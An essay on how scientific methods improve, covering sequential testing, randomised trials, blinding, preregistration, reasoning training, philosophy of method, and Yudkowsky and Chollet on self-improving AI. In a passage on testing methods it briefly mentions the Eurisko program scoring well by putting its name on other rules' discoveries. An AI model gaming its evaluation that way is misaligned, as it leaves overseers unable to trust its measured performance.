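The usual method is to fix the number of flips beforehand and count the heads. In n flips, a fair coin gives 0.5n heads on average and a biased one 0.6n, so the two averages are 0.1n apart. Chance scatters the results around each average, with a standard deviation of 0.5√n for the fair coin and 0.49√n for the biased one. For a 1% risk, the dividing line has to be 2.326 standard deviations from each average. The gap must therefore be

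0.1n = 2.326 × (0.5√n + 0.49√n)

which gives √n = 23.03 and n = 530. The person flips the coin 530 times and calls it biased if at least 292 flips are heads.

If the odds that the coin is biased start out even, and 130 of the first 200 flips land heads, the odds rise to more than 3,000 to 1, so the other 330 flips are almost pointless.

The statistician Abraham Wald worked out a better test during the Second World War. After each flip, the person updates the odds that the coin is biased. Heads multiplies the odds by 0.6/0.5 = 1.2, and tails by 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. The person stops when the odds reach 99 to 1 in either direction.

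It is easier to calculate how long this takes with logarithms, because they turn multiplication into addition. If the coin is biased, each flip adds on average

0.6 × ln 1.2 + 0.4 × ln 0.8 = 0.0201

to the logarithm of the odds. She stops when it reaches ln 99, or 4.595, in the right direction 99% of the time and in the wrong direction 1% of the time. The average total is therefore 0.98 × 4.595 = 4.503, and 4.503 / 0.0201 is about 224 flips. (For a fair coin the same calculation gives 221. In practice the test takes a handful more, because the last flip usually overshoots the line.)

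Wald's method saves more than half of the flips, although an unlucky run will occasionally take more than 530. He also proved that when the coin is biased, no procedure that learns only from the flips can achieve the same error rates with fewer than 224 flips on average, because each flip provides only a limited amount of evidence. A superhuman mind could not beat that limit, and statisticians have known how to come close to it since the 1940s, so no worthwhile improvement remains to be found for this problem.

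But the floor depends on the experiment. Suppose spinning the coin on a table exaggerates the bias, so that the biased coin lands heads 90% of the time while a fair one still lands heads half the time. Each spin of the biased coin then adds 0.368 to the logarithm on average, and the floor drops to about 12 spins. Wald's analysis made the test two to three times as efficient, and noticing that one could spin the coin made it about eighteen times more efficient again.

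These figures come from an invented coin and don't generalize to science as a whole, but they do show where to look for improvement. Once the hypotheses and experiment are chosen, the best possible analysis may be only modestly better than a good existing one. Coming up with the hypotheses and the experiment is much more open-ended, and no theorem limits how well it can be done.

Saving flips also conflicts with saving time. Wald's method works only if the results come in one by one. Someone in a hurry with 530 identical coins would flip them all at once and have the answer in a second, though she would use more than twice as many flips. The time saved matters a good deal when each result takes years.

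### Mathematics and ageing

In mathematics, checking an answer is often quick and needs no laboratory. In 1903 the American mathematician Frank Cole showed that 2⁶⁷ − 1, a 21-digit number, is 193,707,721 times 761,838,257,287. He reportedly said it took him three years of Sundays to find the factors. Anyone could check the multiplication in an hour, and a computer can now find the factors in less than a second.

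Proofs are similar, because a computer can check every step of a proof written in enough detail. A machine can therefore make a million attempts and find out which worked, as AlphaGo Zero could with games of Go. The difficulty is in the search. If there are 30 plausible moves at each step, a 20-step proof is one of about 3.5 × 10²⁹ possibilities. A mathematician who could correctly rule out half the moves at each step would have about a million times fewer possibilities to try. Kelly's objection has little force here, and better methods of guessing could bring very large gains. The objection would have more force if applied to choosing which theorems are worth proving, because no computer can check that.

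Ageing research is nearly the opposite case. The New Yorker's *How to Live Forever and Get Rich Doing It* (2025) describes the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis telling a meeting of longevity clinics that no human can understand the billions of chemical reactions that occur in each of our cells every second. He puts his hopes in AI and in robots that will soon run a million experiments a day. Robots can do that with cells in dishes, but a million one-day experiments can't replace one that lasts thirty years.

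Suppose a drug cuts the yearly death rate among people in their seventies from 2% to 1.6%. To distinguish this from no effect, with the same 1% risks of error as in the coin example, researchers would have to wait for about 1,700 deaths. If they gave the drug to half of 10,000 volunteers and the death rates stayed constant, the trial would take nearly ten years. With 100,000 volunteers, it would take about one year. So adding volunteers can sometimes save time, as flipping many coins at once does. But if the drug slows a kind of damage that takes fifteen years to kill anyone, the trial will take at least fifteen years, however many volunteers there are.

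Better thinkers can sometimes avoid the wait by finding an experiment that has already happened. Children inherit versions of their parents' genes more or less at random, and some versions act like a mild, lifelong dose of a drug. In 2006 researchers reported that people born with certain versions of the gene PCSK9 had low cholesterol and much less heart disease. Drug companies could infer what decades of blocking that gene's protein would probably do, years before any such drug was on sale. They still had to run trials, but had a much better idea of what to try.

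*Think Twice* suggests that changing the goal could also save time. Doctors might not need to understand everything about how cells age if they could repair the damage faster than it builds up. That would reduce the number of experiments, but finding out whether the repairs help people live longer would take just as long.

A blood test that predicted how long people would live would be like spinning the coin, because researchers could measure a drug's effect in months. A superhuman mind might very quickly find a promising test using blood samples that hospitals already have frozen. But a drug can improve the result of a blood test without making anyone live longer. To rule that out for the first drug of a new kind, researchers would have to give it to people and wait until enough of them had died. Later drugs that worked the same way might not need such a long trial.

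## How better methods were found, and whether people reasoned better for them

Random assignment, in which chance decides which volunteers get a new drug, became routine in medicine only after the Second World War. Preregistration, which means filing a study's predictions and planned analysis before seeing the data, spread through medicine from about 2000 and through psychology in the 2010s. Both changes are well documented, so they are useful for testing steps 1 to 3 of the argument, which hold that people had poor methods, found better ones unaided and reasoned better as a result.

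### Fisher's field plots

A farmer who wants to know whether manure raises his yields can manure one plot and leave the next one alone. If the manured plot yields 10% more, either the manure worked or that plot had better soil. Agricultural scientists before Ronald Fisher knew this, so they repeated each treatment on many plots, usually in a regular pattern that spread it evenly across the field. This made the error smaller, but they still didn't know how large the remaining error was.

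Fisher (1926), in *The arrangement of field experiments*, thought experimenters had confused making an experiment precise with finding out how precise it is, and he set out to separate the two aims. Speed (1990), in *Introduction to "The Arrangement of Field Experiments"*, goes through his reasoning. If a treated plot yields 10% more than an untreated one, the gap means little until someone knows how often two plots with the same treatment differ by that much. Fisher reckoned that a farmer relying on experience alone would need about 500 years of records to say what gap turns up by chance one year in twenty. Ten years would be enough if the farmer trusted the mathematical theory of errors. If those ten years gave a standard error of 3%, any gap above about 6.7% would be significant by that standard. Fisher argued that the farmer could do without earlier records if he repeated the treatment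 on several plots and chose them at random.

Suppose a farmer draws lots to choose which four of eight plots get manure. There are 70 possible draws, all equally likely. If manure makes no difference, each plot would have yielded the same whichever draw came up. So he can work out from a single harvest what the gap between the two groups would have been under each of the other 69 draws. If the four manured plots have the four highest yields, luck alone would produce that result in only one draw out of 70.

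With a regular pattern, there were no other draws to compare. If the soil varied in step with the pattern, perhaps because of old plough ridges, experimenters could not tell from the results. *Technique of Field Experiments*, from a conference at Fisher's research station, warns that many layouts allow no strictly valid estimate of the error. In *A Test of the Supposed Precision of Systematic Arrangements*, Barbacki and Fisher (1936) complained that experimenters had paired plots without randomising for so long that they had come to think pairing was enough.

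William Gosset, a statistician at the Guinness brewery who published as "Student", disagreed. He favoured the half-drill strip, in which the farmer sowed a different variety from each half of a seed drill, so that the two grew side by side across the field. Gosset thought the extra precision mattered more than a theoretically valid estimate of error, and Speed agrees. Speed also points out that the error Fisher worked hard to measure, between plots in a single year, is often much smaller than the variation between years or farms.

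Berry (2015), in *The resisted rise of randomisation in experimental design*, finds that plant scientists at Cambridge were unenthusiastic about Fisher's method of randomisation, and that half-drill strips remained in wide use for at least a decade after it appeared. The scientists wanted trials under normal farming conditions that farmers could inspect and discuss with them. Small, randomly placed plots made this harder, so the scientists' resistance was at least partly practical.

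### Sealed envelopes

Doctors needed fair comparisons at least as much as farmers did. *Use of randomisation in the Medical Research Council's clinical trial of streptomycin* (Yoshioka, 1998) describes sanocrysin, a gold compound that was a popular treatment for tuberculosis for about ten years from 1925. Some patients with tuberculosis recover on their own, so a doctor with no untreated patients for comparison could easily credit the gold. In 1931 a team in Detroit sorted 24 patients into two matched groups and tossed a coin to decide which would get sanocrysin. The other group, who got injections of distilled water, did better.

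Researchers usually formed groups by alternation, treating every second patient. Thomas Graham Balfour used it in 1854 to test whether belladonna prevented scarlet fever in 151 boys, taking them alternately from a list so that nobody could accuse him of choosing (Iain Chalmers, 2010, *Why the 1948 MRC trial of streptomycin used treatment allocation based on random numbers*). According to the James Lind Library, an online collection on the history of medical testing, researchers began to use alternation in earnest around 1900, notably against plague and cholera in India.

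When doctors treat every other patient, a doctor who knows that the next one will go untreated can hold back a patient he wants to treat. In 1933 the statistician Austin Bradford Hill noticed that the groups in a pneumonia study by Britain's Medical Research Council (MRC) were unequal in size, which could not have happened if the doctors had alternated strictly. Iain Chalmers concludes that Hill saw the need to hide the sequence from whoever admitted the patients.

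Hill put this into practice in the Medical Research Council's trial of streptomycin, an antibiotic, for tuberculosis of the lungs. He used random numbers to draw up a list of assignments for each sex at each hospital, and put them in numbered, sealed envelopes. Staff at a central office opened an envelope only after a panel had accepted the patient. *Streptomycin treatment of pulmonary tuberculosis* (1948) reported that 4 of the 55 patients given streptomycin died within six months, compared with 14 of the 52 who were not given it.

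Iain Chalmers argues that statistical theory, including Fisher's, had little to do with the trial. Another article in the collection, *J Guy Scadding and the move from alternation to randomization*, maintains that random assignment has no statistical advantage over strict alternation and that the trial was a landmark because it concealed the sequence of assignments. The statistical claim seems right for patients, who rarely arrive in an order that alternates between mild and severe cases, though alternation would be riskier in a ploughed field. Drawing lots therefore corrected two different faults, by giving farmers a way to measure their error and by stopping doctors from knowing which treatment came next.

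Politics also helped. Tuberculosis killed some 25,000 people a year in Britain, the BBC broadcast appeals for streptomycin, and a black market emerged. Yoshioka found that the word "random" does not appear in the MRC's 1946 files on the drug. He thinks that Hill wanted comparable groups and that officials accepted the scheme partly because it spared doctors from deciding who would get the drug. When a senior physician caught tuberculosis, the MRC found him a supply outside the trial rather than interfere with the envelopes.

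### What the safeguards are worth

Researchers adopted these precautions decades before anyone had measured how much difference they made. Schulz and colleagues (1995), in *Empirical evidence of bias*, compared 250 trials of care in pregnancy and childbirth. Their measure was the odds ratio, which divides the odds of a bad outcome with the treatment by the odds without it. Trials that concealed the assignments inadequately exaggerated the benefit by 41%. At that rate a useless treatment, with a true odds ratio of 1, would appear to have one of 0.59. Trials whose authors didn't make clear how they had concealed the assignments exaggerated it by 30%, and trials that were not double-blind by 17%. (In a double-blind trial, neither the patients nor the people treating or assessing them know who got what.)

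The result for blinding has not held up well. Moustgaard, Clayton and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials*, examined 1,153 trials in 142 meta-analyses, each of which pools the trials on one question. They divided the odds ratio in trials without blinding by the odds ratio in trials with it, so a result below 1 would mean that lack of blinding exaggerates benefits. For double-blinding, the result was 1.02, with a plausible range from 0.90 to 1.13. This range excludes an average effect as large as the 17% that Schulz's team found.

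For some kinds of blinding, there was too little data to settle much. The ratio for patients who reported their own symptoms was 0.91, but plausible values ranged from 0.61 to 1.34. Trials with and without blinding also differ in other ways, and researchers may try harder to blind trials where they expect the most bias, which would hide the benefit of blinding.

A better test is to have blinded and unblinded assessors judge outcomes within the same trial. In *The impact of blinding on trial results*, Pitre, Kirsh and colleagues (2023) pooled three such studies, covering 83 trials, and got a ratio of 0.86 (range 0.81 to 0.92). So assessors who know who got the treatment probably see somewhat more benefit. Lack of blinding may affect results for side effects even more. In *Influence of lack of blinding on the estimation of medication-related harms*, the odds ratio for harm was about a third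 lower in trials where patients knew what they were taking.

Generating the random sequence properly seems to matter only a little. *Empirical evidence of study design biases in randomized trials*, a review of 24 studies, found that trials with a badly generated or poorly described sequence exaggerate effects by about 7%, and that poor concealment also causes some exaggeration. The safeguards are probably worth having, but on average most of them correct a modest bias. They matter most for small effects, which many modern trials are designed to detect.

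### Choosing the prediction afterwards

Preregistration deals with an error that random assignment lets through. Suppose a drug does nothing and researchers measure twenty unrelated outcomes, each with the usual 5% chance of a false positive. The chance that at least one will look significant is

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%

If they report only that one, readers will see a properly randomised trial with a significant result and have no way to know about the other nineteen.

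Psychologists noticed how serious this was in 2011, when Daryl Bem published nine experiments that seemed to show people sensing the future. Bem had used the ordinary methods of his field, so colleagues who doubted his results had reason to doubt others obtained the same way. That same year, Joseph Simmons, Leif Nelson and Uri Simonsohn published *False-Positive Psychology*, which reported a significant result showing that listening to a Beatles song made students about a year and a half younger. They got this result by recording many variables and reporting only the combination that produced it. In their simulations, four common practices of this kind together raised the rate of false positives from 5% to 61%. In 2015, a large group called the Open Science Collaboration published the results of repeating 100 psychology experiments. Of the original experiments, 97% had reported significant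 results, but only 36% of the repeats did.

The new rule required researchers to file their hypothesis and planned analysis with a public registry in advance. In a stricter version, the registered report, a journal also reviews the plan and decides whether to publish before anyone knows the results.

Medicine had started registering trials earlier. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, looked at 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease funded by a US government institute. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 (57%) reported a significant benefit on their main outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published from 2000 on. All of the later trials, but none of the earlier ones, had been registered before publication.

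Registration began for every trial at the same time, so nobody can separate its effect from the effects of other changes around 2000. Kaplan and Irvin rule out tougher comparisons as an explanation for the fall, because about 60% of trials used a placebo in both periods. They say better routine care may have left new treatments less room to improve outcomes, and they do not claim that registration caused the fall.

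Their list of trials suggests another possible cause, a difference in what the trials measured. About half of the older trials judged a drug by something like blood pressure, weight or the width of an artery, which is easier to change than the number of deaths. But this can't explain the whole fall, because among trials that counted deaths, heart attacks, strokes and similar events, 7 of the 14 older ones reported a benefit, compared with 1 of the 21 later ones.

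The best evidence that registration mattered comes from the later trials' other measurements. In 12 of the 25, the drug had a significant benefit on some cardiovascular measure that the researchers had not named as their main outcome. If they had been free to choose their main outcome afterwards, they might have reported success in nearly half of these trials.

The contrast in psychology is just as large. In *An Excess of Positive Results*, Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021) checked the first hypothesis in each of 152 ordinary papers and 71 registered reports. The ordinary papers supported it 96% of the time and the registered reports 44%. The true success rate of everything psychologists tried can't be 96%, because even if all their hypotheses were true, studies with an 80% chance of detecting a real effect would succeed only 80% of the time.

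Some of the gap probably comes from what researchers submit. Many registered reports repeat earlier studies, often because someone doubts them. But even among the 30 that tested new hypotheses, only half had positive results.

The best way to check whether published findings are true is to repeat the work, since a fall in positive results doesn't show that more of them are true. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), in *Nature*, describes attempts to replicate 274 positive claims from papers published between 2009 and 2018. About 55% of the claims and 49% of the papers held up, though the rate ranged from 29% to 75% across thirteen measures of success. Most of these papers appeared before preregistration was common, so the results provide a baseline for judging the reform but don't show whether it worked.

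### A success story that fell apart

For a while, psychologists appeared to have the missing evidence. In 2023, John Protzko and his co-authors claimed in *Nature Human Behaviour* that new findings replicate very well when researchers preregister their studies, use large samples and follow the original procedures closely. According to Neuroscience News, four laboratories had spent six years discovering and replicating 16 effects. One author called the result "an existence proof" that findings could replicate this well.

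The journal retracted the paper in 2024. Jessica Hullman (2024), in *Well, today we find our heroes flying along smoothly…*, quotes the retraction notice, according to which the authors had misstated what the project was designed to test and wrongly claimed to have preregistered the analyses behind the title. They had also chosen measures and analyses after seeing the data. The authors included prominent campaigners against these practices.

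Hullman, a computer scientist who reviewed the paper for the journal's investigation, found a further problem in the pilot studies. The paper's argument depended on the pilots following the same strict practices as the main studies. The paper claimed that the pilots had been preregistered, but she could find only a handful of the registrations. She no longer believes that adopting a few rituals can turn results into solid science. The statistician Andrew Gelman agrees in a comment that preregistration "can make good science better" but cannot rescue a badly conceived study. He adds that many published papers have similar faults and are not retracted.

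The episode removes the most direct evidence that preregistration and related practices make findings more reliable. It doesn't show that these practices fail, because the researchers had not followed the preregistration rule for the disputed claim. Critics could trace the faults only because the researchers had put the project's files online, as the reformers recommend.

### Design and selection

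Individuals clearly designed both random assignment and registered reports. Fisher worked out random assignment by argument, and Speed notes that when Fisher published his 1926 paper, he could not point to one experiment that anyone had successfully designed and analysed on its principles. From 1976, before the replication crisis made registered reports popular, the psychologist Martin Johnson offered something similar in a journal of parapsychology, a field where people were reluctant to believe positive results without extra precautions.

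But a good design needed favorable circumstances to spread. Agricultural researchers took up Fisher's ideas quickly, which Speed attributes largely to the central position of Fisher's station in research across Britain and its empire. A shortage of streptomycin helped Hill, and a 1997 American law created the main registry for trials. Psychologists largely ignored Johnson's idea for more than thirty years, until Bem's paper embarrassed the field.

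So people devised the methods deliberately, as stated in step 2, but which ones were adopted depended on circumstances. Measured performance had little influence, because the measurements came later. People may have designed other methods that were as good but were never adopted because no emergency created a need for them.

### Whether individuals reason better

The envelopes made it harder for doctors to act on their biases, but they did not make the doctors any fairer. Strevens thinks the rules of scientific argument work on biased scientists in much the same way. Step 3 is the stronger claim that people themselves came to reason better.

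Training in statistics doesn't correct everyone's intuitions. In 1971 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked research psychologists about an experiment with 20 people that had given a barely significant result, and how likely a repeat with 10 people was to be significant too. The typical answer was 85%, but a reasonable one would have been about 48%. The psychologists knew the formulas but still intuitively trusted small samples, which was one cause of the replication crisis forty years later.

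Schooling raises scores on intelligence tests. In *How Much Does Education Improve Intelligence?* (2018), Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob pooled 42 data sets covering more than 600,000 people. Clever children tend to stay at school longer, so they used three kinds of study designed to separate the effect of schooling from that of earlier ability. The estimated gain for each extra year of education was about 1 IQ point in studies comparing people who had scored equally well when younger, about 2 in studies comparing people before and after a government raised the school-leaving age, and about 5 in studies comparing children born just before and just after the cut-off date for starting school.

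This is strong evidence that education causes part of the difference, but it is less clear what education improves. In a study of Scots tested at 11 and again at 70, Ritchie and two colleagues found that education was linked to better results on particular tests rather than to general ability. Intelligence tests also do not measure all the errors in reasoning that the methods of science are meant to correct. Keith Stanovich and his colleagues have found that more intelligent people are almost as prone as others to judge evidence in favour of their own side.

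The philosopher and psychologist James Flynn documented a much larger change. Average IQ scores in many countries rose by about three points a decade for most of the twentieth century, a trend now called the Flynn effect. Flynn attributed the rise to people having put on "scientific spectacles". Asked what dogs and rabbits have in common, a modern child says that both are mammals. Flynn thought a child in 1900 would have said that you use dogs to hunt rabbits, which is true and more useful but earns a low score.

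He also drew on the psychologist Alexander Luria's interviews with Central Asian peasants in the early 1930s. Luria told them that all bears in the far north, where there is snow, are white, and that a certain place is in the far north. When he asked what colour the bears there were, one man answered that he had seen only a black bear and did not talk about what he had not seen. The man was able to reason, but he would not reason from a premise he had no grounds to believe.

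The pattern of gains fits Flynn's account. Between 1947 and 2002, American children gained about 24 points on the test that asks what two things have in common, but only about 2 on arithmetic and on general knowledge. The children had acquired habits of classifying things and thinking hypothetically. This is the closest thing to direct support for step 3. But the gains can't be a rise in all-round intelligence, because at face value they mean the average person in 1900 would have scored about 70, low enough for a modern psychologist to suspect a disability. The gains can also reverse, as they did among Norwegian conscripts born after the mid-1970s. Bernt Bratsberg and Ole Rogeberg found in 2018 that this fall appeared even between brothers, so changes in which families had children can't explain it.

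The most careful test of whether people can learn to judge better is the Good Judgment Project, which recruited thousands of volunteers for a forecasting tournament that an American intelligence agency ran from 2011 to 2015. The organisers randomly assigned some volunteers to a course of less than an hour that taught them, for example, to start from how often similar events had happened and to average several estimates. The volunteers then forecast elections, wars and prices.

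The organisers scored each forecast by squaring the difference between the probability given and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Someone who gives an event a 70% chance scores 0.09 if it happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, so lower is better. Welton Chang and his colleagues reported in 2016 that the course improved scores by 6% to 11% in each of the four years. An average score of 0.20 would have fallen to between 0.18 and 0.19, which is a small gain but a remarkable one for an hour's training. The gain carried over from one political subject to another, but the task stayed the same, and the volunteers were mostly educated people who enjoyed forecasting.

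It is harder to show that training in reasoning carries over to everyday life. In the 1980s Richard Nisbett and his colleagues had researchers phone students in a statistics course at home, supposedly for a survey about sport. One question was why the best new baseball player of the year usually does less well in his second season. Students at the end of the course were more likely than those at the start to see that an exceptional season is partly luck. Nisbett's group also found that two years of graduate study in psychology or medicine improved reasoning about evidence in ordinary life, while two years of chemistry did not. Chemists can usually purify their samples, so they get less practice with comparisons that other factors could distort.

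In 2019 Anne-Laure Sellier and two colleagues tested business students with a case based on the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger. Students who had already played a training game about confirmation bias were less likely to choose the mistaken course, although nobody had told them the case was related to the game.

Exercises meant to strengthen general mental abilities do worse. When Giovanni Sala, Fernand Gobet and others pooled the research on memory drills, music lessons and video games in 2019, they found about zero benefit to unrelated abilities after allowing for weak control groups and unpublished failures. People seem able to learn a rule and sometimes use it elsewhere, but not to become generally cleverer by practice. So step 3 is only modestly true of individuals, and most of the improvement since 1900 in what people can find out must come from rules, records and instruments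 that no individual carries in their head.

### Rebuilding the boat at sea

All these researchers used methods to judge methods. Kaplan and Irvin, for instance, used a significance test to study whether earlier researchers had abused significance tests. This looks circular, and a superhuman mind would face the same problem. If it judges a new method by its old one, it may inherit the old one's faults, and if it judges the new method by that method's own standards, it will learn nothing.

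The Austrian philosopher Otto Neurath compared people who revise their knowledge to sailors who can only rebuild their ship at sea. They can replace any plank, but only while standing on others. Hill, for example, noticed the fault in alternation by counting patients, which required him to trust counting but not alternation or random numbers.

One good way to test a method without relying on the method itself is to try it on a problem with a known answer. In 1911 two British researchers reported the yields of a field of mangolds, a root crop, which they had treated identically and harvested in small plots. Since every plot had the same treatment, anyone who found a treatment effect had made a mistake. Speed describes how Fisher laid experimental designs over such data to see how precise the designs were. The Beatles experiment also had a known answer, since songs don't make people younger.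 Supporters and opponents of a method can both accept a test like this as long as they agree on the answer and the arithmetic.

The American philosopher Larry Laudan built this idea into a general theory in the 1980s. He treated a rule of method as a claim that a certain means serves a certain end, for example that blinding patients helps researchers learn whether a drug works. Such a claim can be wrong, and people can check it against the record of those who followed the rule. New knowledge can also make new rules necessary. In Laudan's example, doctors began to hide from patients which treatment they were getting after learning how often people improve on a dummy pill, and to hide it from each other after learning that a doctor's expectations also matter.

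The standard objection is that a good record proves nothing about the next case unless one already accepts that what has worked will go on working, which is itself a rule of method. Laudan replied that all sides in debates about method accept some version of this rule, so they can start from there. The British philosopher John Worrall answered in 1988 that at least one standard then stays fixed. He argued that if every standard could change, nobody could say that later methods were better and not merely different.

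Worrall has a point, but it only slightly weakens the argument from history, because a few assumptions can stay fixed while everything built on them changes a great deal. Fisher and Gosset, for example, both accepted that experience is a guide to the future, and so would any mind capable of science.

A more practical difficulty is that the parties may want different things from a method. Tests on uniform fields could show how precise a layout was, but not whether precision mattered more than a valid estimate of error, or whether either mattered more than having a trial that farmers would copy. Berry concludes that in such cases people may be unable to agree on a best method even with the same evidence.

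Researchers also don't always go by a method's track record. Moustgaard and colleagues found no average effect of blinding, but still recommended that trials keep it, at least until someone has repeated their study. That is sensible, since there is a strong argument for blinding, their method had known weaknesses, and some earlier studies had found an effect. But they gave the argument for blinding more weight than their own test of its results, which is not quite how Laudan thought methods are justified.

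A method may do well on tests with known answers and badly on the open questions people care about, which differ from the test questions in ways nobody can list in advance. Somebody must also keep the answers out of reach of whatever is taking the test, because a method can do well without being good, as one of Eurisko's rules did by putting its name on other rules' discoveries.

### Whether science ever had a fixed method

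The philosopher Paul Feyerabend thought the search for rules of scientific method was a mistake. In *Against Method* (1975), he argued that for every such rule, however sensible, there were times when scientists made progress by breaking it.

His main example was Galileo's defence of the idea that the Earth moves. Opponents argued that a moving Earth would carry a tower away while a stone fell from it, yet the stone lands at the tower's foot. Galileo could not prove them wrong, but he persuaded people to think of the stone as sharing the tower's motion, so that it would land at the foot whether or not the Earth moved. He also relied on a telescope whose workings nobody could properly explain, and when he showed it to scholars in Bologna in 1610, some could not see the moons of Jupiter that he said were there. Under a strict rule that scientists must drop theories that conflict with accepted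 observations, he would have had to give up.

Feyerabend concluded that the only principle that would never have held science back is "anything goes". He later explained that this was what a believer in universal rules would have to say after looking closely at history, not his own advice.

His examples are good evidence that no single rule governed every advance, but much weaker evidence that methods don't improve, because a rule can make right answers more likely without working every time. Galileo's rule-breaking also kept the idea that the Earth moves under consideration but didn't prove it. The first direct evidence of that motion came from James Bradley's measurements of the stars in the 1720s, after more than a century of improvements to telescopes.

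Even the MRC did not apply its new method uniformly. Yoshioka notes that alongside the famous trial, it gave streptomycin to patients with two forms of tuberculosis that had always been fatal, and used no control group for them. It didn't need one, because any patient who survived was evidence that the drug worked. The doctors could safely omit the control group because they understood its purpose. A mind that had learned only to follow the best available rule would have assigned half of those patients to a control group and left them to die.

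## Whether gains in method compound or run down

Hill's sealed envelopes came about twenty years after Fisher's paper on drawing lots, and medicine took another half-century to start registering trials. A superhuman mind's methods would compound only if each improvement made the next one easier to find, by enough to offset the easiest improvements having been found first. Yudkowsky gives an example from programming in which every step works but the process still runs down.

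An optimising compiler translates the code that programmers write into instructions for a processor and makes the resulting program faster. The compiler is itself a program, so someone could run it on its own code, use the faster version to compile that code again, and keep going. Normally this achieves nothing after the first round, because the faster compiler applies the same rules and produces the same output. Yudkowsky therefore imagines a compiler that never has time to try every speed-up it could look for, so a faster version can try more of them.

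Suppose the first round makes the compiler 20% faster. In the second round it gets 20% more done, so it finds speed-ups worth 24% instead of 20%. The third round brings the total to 24.8% and the fourth to 24.96%. Each round adds a fifth of what the previous one added, so the total gain S is

S = 20% + 4% + 0.8% + 0.16% + …

Multiplying S by 0.2 gives the same series without its first term, so S − 0.2S = 20%, and S = 25%. The compiler will never be more than 25% faster than the original, however often it recompiles itself.

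The outcome depends on k, the ratio of each gain to the one before, which is 0.2 for the compiler. With k = 0.9, the same first gain of 20% would lead to further gains that approach a total of 200%. At k = 1 there is no ceiling, because every round adds another 20 points, and after fifty rounds the compiler would be eleven times as fast as the original. At k = 1.1 it would be more than 230 times as fast. Eurisko behaved like a system with k below 1, since its changes to itself eventually stopped leading to further ones.

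The compiler also improves only its machinery. It works through the same list of ideas faster, with no improvement in how those ideas are chosen.

### Chollet's pool of discoveries

Five years before the essay that Yudkowsky answered, Chollet (2012) built a model in which gains always diminish. In *The Singularity is not coming*, he imagines a new field of science with 100 possible discoveries. Each discovery has a random impact between 0 and 100 and takes a random amount of effort between 0 and 100. Researchers enter the field one at a time, and each has 100 points of effort for a whole career. They choose the remaining discoveries that give the most total impact for those points.

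In the model, the first researcher takes the discoveries that are both important and easy. Over 100 runs, the first researcher's impact averaged 801 points, the second's 310 and the third's 246.

Chollet's figures don't fit the exponential decline he describes. In an exponential decline, each researcher's contribution would be the same fraction of the one before, but here the second is 39% of the first and the third is 79% of the second. Under his assumptions, the researchers' combined impact grows roughly as the square root of their combined effort, at least for the first sixteen or so researchers. That rule gives totals of 801, 1,133 and 1,387 for one, two and three researchers, close to his totals of 801, 1,111 and 1,357.

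The difference matters because Chollet's main claim is that science advances linearly. He thinks the number of scientists grows exponentially, discoveries get exponentially harder, and the two cancel out. But under the square-root rule, each doubling of total effort multiplies total impact by about 1.4. If effort grew exponentially, impact would too, at half the rate, until the good discoveries ran short. Real science may progress linearly, but that doesn't follow from this model.

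Chollet then replaces the researchers with an AI that builds each discovery into its own code. Each discovery speeds up the search for the next, but is worth less than the one before by a fixed factor. If the first is worth 100 points and each later one is worth half the one before, the total approaches 200 points. The AI's speed depends on that total, so it levels off too. After that, the AI makes discoveries at a steady rate, but each is worth half the last, so its progress slows towards zero.

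This is the same series as the compiler's, and the result follows from the assumption that the total value of all discoveries is finite. Chollet acknowledges that with infinitely many discoveries available, progress would be proportional to effort, and he says his conclusion seems intuitive "if you admit that there is only so much" to discover about intelligence. Someone who expects an intelligence explosion could reject that premise. A finite pool can also be very large. Chollet accepts that with enough big discoveries to make, the AI's progress might be exponential for a while, and we can't use his model to predict how far the AI would get before it slowed down.

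Chollet also considers the objection that science keeps opening new fields, as the invention of the transistor did. He answers by applying the same model one level up, with a finite supply of new fields that get harder to find. Better methods would have an effect at this level too. Random assignment, for example, made small effects much easier to establish in medicine, farming and psychology at once, whereas the model fixes the effort each discovery takes before anyone starts work. Chollet says he had no data for any of this and invites others to test it.

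### Physics, wheat and chess ratings

Chollet's evidence for linear progress is mostly his impression of several fields. The number of scientists grew about tenfold every fifty years in the twentieth century, but he thinks physics advanced no more between 1940 and 1990 than in the fifty years before. Computers had become a million times faster since 1960, but he reckons their algorithms had become only a few times better. He later added a link to a 2018 article by Patrick Collison and Michael Nielsen, who had asked scientists to compare pairs of Nobel Prize discoveries. Physicists tended to rate discoveries from the 1910s to the 1930s above later ones, while scientists in chemistry and medicine rated later discoveries slightly higher.

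By 2017 Chollet had extended the claim to self-improving systems in general, which he said progress linearly or level off. In MIRI's reply, Yudkowsky calls this "refuted by a single glance at world GDP". The world economy has compounded for centuries, he argues, so everything it needs must either have kept up or become unnecessary. People did not run out of wheat in 1200, because when something gets scarce they look for a way round the shortage. Yudkowsky blames the linear pace of recent science on bureaucracy, which he wouldn't expect to hold back a single mind.

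GDP is a fair answer to the general claim, but it is weak evidence about physics. The two men are measuring different things, and the same progress can be linear on one scale and exponential on another. Forethought gives the example of chess's Elo scale, on which a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. If a program gains 100 points a year, its rating rises linearly, but its odds against a fixed opponent grow exponentially, by 78% a year. Nobody has a scale for how well people understand physics, so it is hard to say what Chollet means when he writes that we didn't "get" it fifty times better.

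A direct measure of method would be how much evidence or time people need to answer a question of fixed difficulty. Economic output and lists of great discoveries don't measure this. Wald's way of telling two coins apart with fewer than half the flips was a gain in method by that standard. Such figures would be very hard to compile for science as a whole.

### Eighteen times as many researchers

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economist Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues examined how much research it took to sustain the rate of progress in industries where that rate is well measured. The number of transistors on a computer chip doubled about every two years from the early 1970s to 2014. By the end of that period, each doubling took about eighteen times as many researchers as at the start, so output per researcher had fallen by nearly 7% a year. Bloom's team found similar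 declines in research on crops and medicine. For the American economy as a whole, they estimated that research effort had to double every thirteen years to keep growth steady.

The figure for the whole economy is the easiest to dispute. It depends on total factor productivity, the part of economic output that labour and capital don't explain, and the writer Alexey Guzey and several co-authors objected that this productivity changes for many reasons besides new ideas. In 2025 Teresa Fort and four other economists published *Growth Is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, which followed American firms over 46 years. They found that patents per researcher had risen, with little sign of a general decline in high-quality patents. Patents are a doubtful measure too, since firms can file more of them without inventing anything more important.

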